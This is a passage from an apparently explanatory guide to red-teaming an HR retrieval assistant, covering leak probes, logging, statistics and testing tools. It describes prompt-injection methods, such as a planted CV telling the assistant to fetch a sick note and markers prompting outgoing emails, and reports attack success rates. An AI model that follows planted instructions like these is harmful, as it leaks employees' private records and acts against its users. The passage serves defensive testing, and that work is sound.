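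A nonsense word is harmless and easy to count, but it may be a poor substitute for what an attacker would want. The mailbox assistant that Chang and colleagues attacked sent phishing emails far more readily than it gave a fixed answer. Some markers should therefore be actions, such as sending a blank email to the dummy mailbox, which ordinary code can detect without a judge.

### Logging enough to find the fault

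Unlike an outside tester, the company can record what happens between the question and the reply. For each probe, the log should include the account, the question as typed and as reworded for the search, the passages the retriever fetched, those left after the permission filter, the final context, the reply, and every tool call and outgoing request. It should also record the versions of the model, prompt, index and permission list, because testers won't be able to reproduce a failure later without them.

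| What the log shows | Where to look first |
|---|---|
| The clause is in the corpus, but the retriever didn't fetch it | Search settings, or the way documents split into passages |
| The retriever fetched the clause, but the context lacks it | Permission filter, or the step that cuts long passages |
| The context has the clause, but the reply is a refusal | Model, prompt or output filter |
| The context lacks the clause, but the reply gives a policy | Model or prompt |
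| The context has a restricted passage | Document label, permission filter or stored answers |
| A search follows a planted instruction | Model, and the limits on its tools |
| The reply looks harmless, but the browser contacted an outside address | The code that displays the answer |

Two faults can produce the same refusal. If an assistant declines to say how much notice an employee must give, the search may have missed the relevant clause, or the model may have received the clause and been too cautious to answer. A stricter prompt would make the excess caution worse and would not fix the search.

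OWASP's *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses* recommends detailed logs of retrieval activity that nobody can alter. If the company keeps such logs for the live assistant, they will contain passages from personnel files. The company has to restrict who can read the logs, because otherwise a support engineer could read those passages there without having to trick the assistant.

### What 600 clean probes establish

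Suppose that none of the 600 permission probes leaks. If each probe had the same independent chance p of leaking, the chance of seeing no leaks in n probes would be

(1 − p)ⁿ

The highest p that is still compatible with a clean result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%. For small p, (1 − p)ⁿ is close to e^(−np), and e^(−3) is about 0.05, so

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. With n = 600, it puts the leak rate below about 0.5%.

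But the probes aren't independent. A permission filter's decision is normally based on the user's role and the document's label, and rewording the question changes neither. If a sick note has the wrong label, all three phrasings will probably leak it, so asking three times adds little. It is then better to count the 200 combinations of role and document, which raises the limit to about 1.5%.

Even 200 may overstate the number of independent checks. Suppose each role's 50 documents sit in five folders of ten, and the system copies each document's label from its folder. A mistake in one folder's label would expose all ten documents, so there are only 20 separate chances to find an error.

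| What passes or fails as a unit | Number tested | Upper limit, 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| A single probe | 600 | 0.5% |
| A role and a document | 200 | 1.5% |
| A role and a folder | 20 | 15% |

(At n = 20 the approximation is getting rough. The exact limit is 13.9%.)

Using ten phrasings instead of three would give 2,000 probes and an apparent limit of 0.15%, but the test would still cover only 200 combinations and 20 folder permissions. Testing more folders would be a better use of the time. If the run with the filter off retrieved the restricted document for only 170 of the 200 combinations, the other 30 did not test the filter, and the limit is 3/170, or about 1.8%.

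All of these limits also assume that the tested cases are a random sample of the cases that will come up. If the tester chose the documents at random, this is roughly true for staff who come across restricted subjects by accident, but not for someone who is looking for a leak. If one combination in 1,000 leaks, a random sample of 200 has an 82% chance of missing every leak. An employee who has heard rumours about her office can try every wording she can think of, reopen an old conversation, or ask a colleague to try from his account. She needs to find only one weak case, and a low average leak rate doesn't show that none exists.

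The same goes for planted instructions. If the assistant ignores 300 markers, the limit of 1% applies only to documents like those 300, not to a CV by an applicant who has read about the company's defences and tried out several drafts. The plan therefore needs some days for skilled people to search for failures using whatever they learn from the logs. They should report what they tried and for how long, and nobody should turn that into a percentage. OWASP similarly warns against dismissing a high-impact outcome just because it was rare in testing.

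### Tests that combine the failures

Each protection can work on its own but fail when combined with another. The most important case is a planted document that triggers a search from an account with more access than the document's author has. To test this, the tester plants a CV containing an instruction to look up an invented employee's sick note. She then uses an HR officer's account to ask the assistant to compare the candidates, once with that CV and once with a copy that lacks the instruction.

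If the assistant searches for the sick note only when the planted CV is present, it has failed, even if the note never appears in the reply. The permission filter won't block the search, because the officer is allowed to read sick notes. Whether the contents then leave the company depends on the available tools and links, and a later product update may add more of them. The tester should repeat this with any automatic job that reads the corpus, such as one that summarises new applications overnight, because these jobs often run unattended under accounts that can open everything.

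The tester should also plant some markers in the handbook versions with missing clauses, because fewer genuine passages compete with them there. When an employee asks about redundancies and the filter correctly withholds the documents, the tester should check that the assistant doesn't say none are planned.

Repairing one failure can cause another. Suppose the company tightens its filter on suspicious passages, and unnecessary refusals rise from 10 to 18 of the 100 answerable questions. Because both tests use the same questions, the tester can look at the ones that changed. Ten went from answered to declined, and two went the other way. If the new filter made no difference, each change would be equally likely to go in either direction, and a split at least this uneven would occur only 3.9% of the time. That is reasonable evidence that the filter did some harm. Had the tester used two separate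 sets of 100 questions, the same rise could easily have been chance (p is about 0.10). The tester can probably find the cause by reading the ten newly declined questions. In an HR handbook, the filter may well be blocking clauses that tell staff to do something.

### What to rerun after a change

OWASP recommends rerunning security tests regularly, and at least before deployment. The full set described here takes about 1,100 runs: 200 for the handbook questions, 600 for permissions and 300 for planted markers. At five seconds each, the runs take about an hour and a half of computer time, so the company can repeat them all after a major change, although reading the doubtful replies takes longer. After a smaller change, it can choose which tests to rerun.

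| Change | What to rerun |
|---|---|
| Model or prompt | All handbook questions and planted markers |
| Embedding model, passage length or number of passages | Handbook questions, retrieval of the markers, and a check that every passage kept its label |
| Permissions, or a user's job | Every affected account and document, including open conversations and stored answers |
| Any filter | Answerable questions, plus the attacks it should stop |
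| A new source of documents | Markers through that source, and its permission labels |

If ordinary code selects the passages, a new model can't change which ones a user may receive, so a short permission test is enough. If the model rewords questions or runs its own searches, the company needs to rerun all 600 probes. A supplier may also replace the model without telling anyone. Running a small set of probes every week would catch some of these changes.

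To test permission changes, the tester should delete a document or withdraw someone's access to it, then keep asking about it until its content stops appearing. OWASP asks for this check on both the index and any stored results. The test measures how long the content remains available after the change, and the HR department has to decide whether that delay is acceptable.

Small changes in the other scores may be noise. *raginject*, an open-source tool for testing RAG systems against planted instructions, has 52 built-in attacks, so one different outcome moves its score by about 0.02. According to its documentation, variation of that size between runs is normal and users should leave a margin. The rules that allow no failures shouldn't have a margin, so one restricted passage in the context is enough to stop a release.

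The people who maintain the assistant will gradually adjust its prompt until it passes the questions they can see. The tester should therefore keep about 30 questions hidden from them, and replace any that become known.

### What official guidance asks for

OWASP's advice comes closest to a procedure. Its section on RAG divides the work into five layers: ingestion, indexing, retrieval, prompt assembly and output. It includes two tests that an HR department could easily forget. In one, the tester forges a document's author or date to see whether the assistant relies on it more. In the other, the tester tries to reconstruct text from the stored vectors, as a thief with a stolen backup might. OWASP says the report must list any untested route as a finding. It also asks for tests with harmless inputs, to check that the defences don't interfere with ordinary use.

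The RAG section has no test for questions that the documents can't answer, and no guidance on how many probes are enough. The first omission is understandable in security guidance, since a system can invent a leave policy without an attacker. OWASP's *AI Testing Guide* is broader, with 32 tests that include separate ones for indirect prompt injection, leaks of sensitive data and hallucinations. Version 1.0 came out in November 2025, according to Srivastava's *OWASP AI Testing Guide (AITG)*.

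OWASP's better-known document ranks risks. The latest edition, *Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026* (OWASP, 2026), was published in August. It lists prompt injection first, disclosure of sensitive information second, and misinformation, which covers invented policies, seventh. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a vote among practitioners counted for three quarters of the ranking and a collection of 7,714 recorded incidents for one quarter. On the incidents alone, prompt injection would have dropped out of the top ten and misinformation would have ranked near the top.

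OWASP's explanation is that companies defend themselves well against prompt injection, so fewer attacks succeed and get recorded in the databases. This is plausible, but attacks that nobody notices don't get recorded either. The HR department shouldn't skip the handbook questions just because a security ranking puts misinformation seventh.

An appendix to the 2026 edition maps the ten risks to nine other frameworks, including MITRE ATLAS and two from NIST. ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems, can help a tester describe an attack in standard terms and notice attacks she has overlooked, but she still has to design the test. NIST's plan for its ARIA pilot adds field testing, which OWASP's procedure lacks. The tester needs field testing to convert a 13% missed refusal rate into a number of wrong answers per month.

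### What the tools automate

Promptfoo is an open-source tool that generates attacks, sends them to an application and scores the replies. Its guide *How to red team RAG applications* describes ready-made tests for prompt injection, personal data, role-based access and hallucination. The guide also shows how to connect a RAG system so that each result includes the retrieved passages, which are part of the log described above.

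The guide's example code passes only the question to the retriever, with no user account. A tester who copied it unchanged would run every probe with the same permissions, so she would need to add a login for each role. The guide's example of a planted instruction puts the text straight into the context, which skips the upload and the search. That example also marks any reply containing the words "account balance" as a failure, so a refusal that used those words would count as a leak.

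*raginject* handles the search better. It can plant a document in the system's own store, submit a question, check whether the search returned the document, and then delete it. It reports retrieval and obedience separately. In one sample, the retriever returned 19 of 52 planted documents and the model followed the instructions in 11 of them (58%), so the whole attack succeeded 21% of the time.

The tool's makers compared it with four others in October 2026. The table covers only built-in features, and a tester could add more to any of the tools.

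| Tool | Instructions in documents | Planting in the system's own store |
|---|---|---|
| *raginject* | 52 fixed attacks | Adds and removes the documents |
| Promptfoo | Generated attacks | Writes the documents, but the tester adds them |
| garak | Sends each attack as a single prompt | No |
| PyRIT | Has a workflow for them | No |
| Giskard | Covers prompt injection in a general scan | No |

The comparison naturally favours the feature that *raginject* was built around. The tool has no adaptive attacks, and its makers recommend Promptfoo or PyRIT for those. Its ready-made connections write text directly to the vector store, so tests that use them miss faults in the PDF reader and the upload screening. A tester can write her own connection that uses the real upload page.

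Simple scoring also produces errors here. By default, *raginject* looks for a marker word in the reply, so it counts a model as having obeyed the planted instruction even if the model only named the word while warning the user. One model lost 8 points to this error in the makers' own tests, and two others lost none. An optional second check has a language model reread only the apparent failures, which costs about a third as much as having it judge every reply.

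In those tests, a single defensive prompt raised the share of attacks blocked from 31% to 85% for GPT-4o mini and from 81% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The documentation warns that a perfect score covers only those attacks on that run. Even if the 52 attacks were a random sample of similar ones and all were blocked, the attack success rate could still be nearly 6%, by the rule of three.

These tools can save the HR department a good deal of work on planted instructions. They can't produce pairs of handbooks that differ by one clause or the rules for which manager may read which appraisal, so somebody who knows the department has to supply both.
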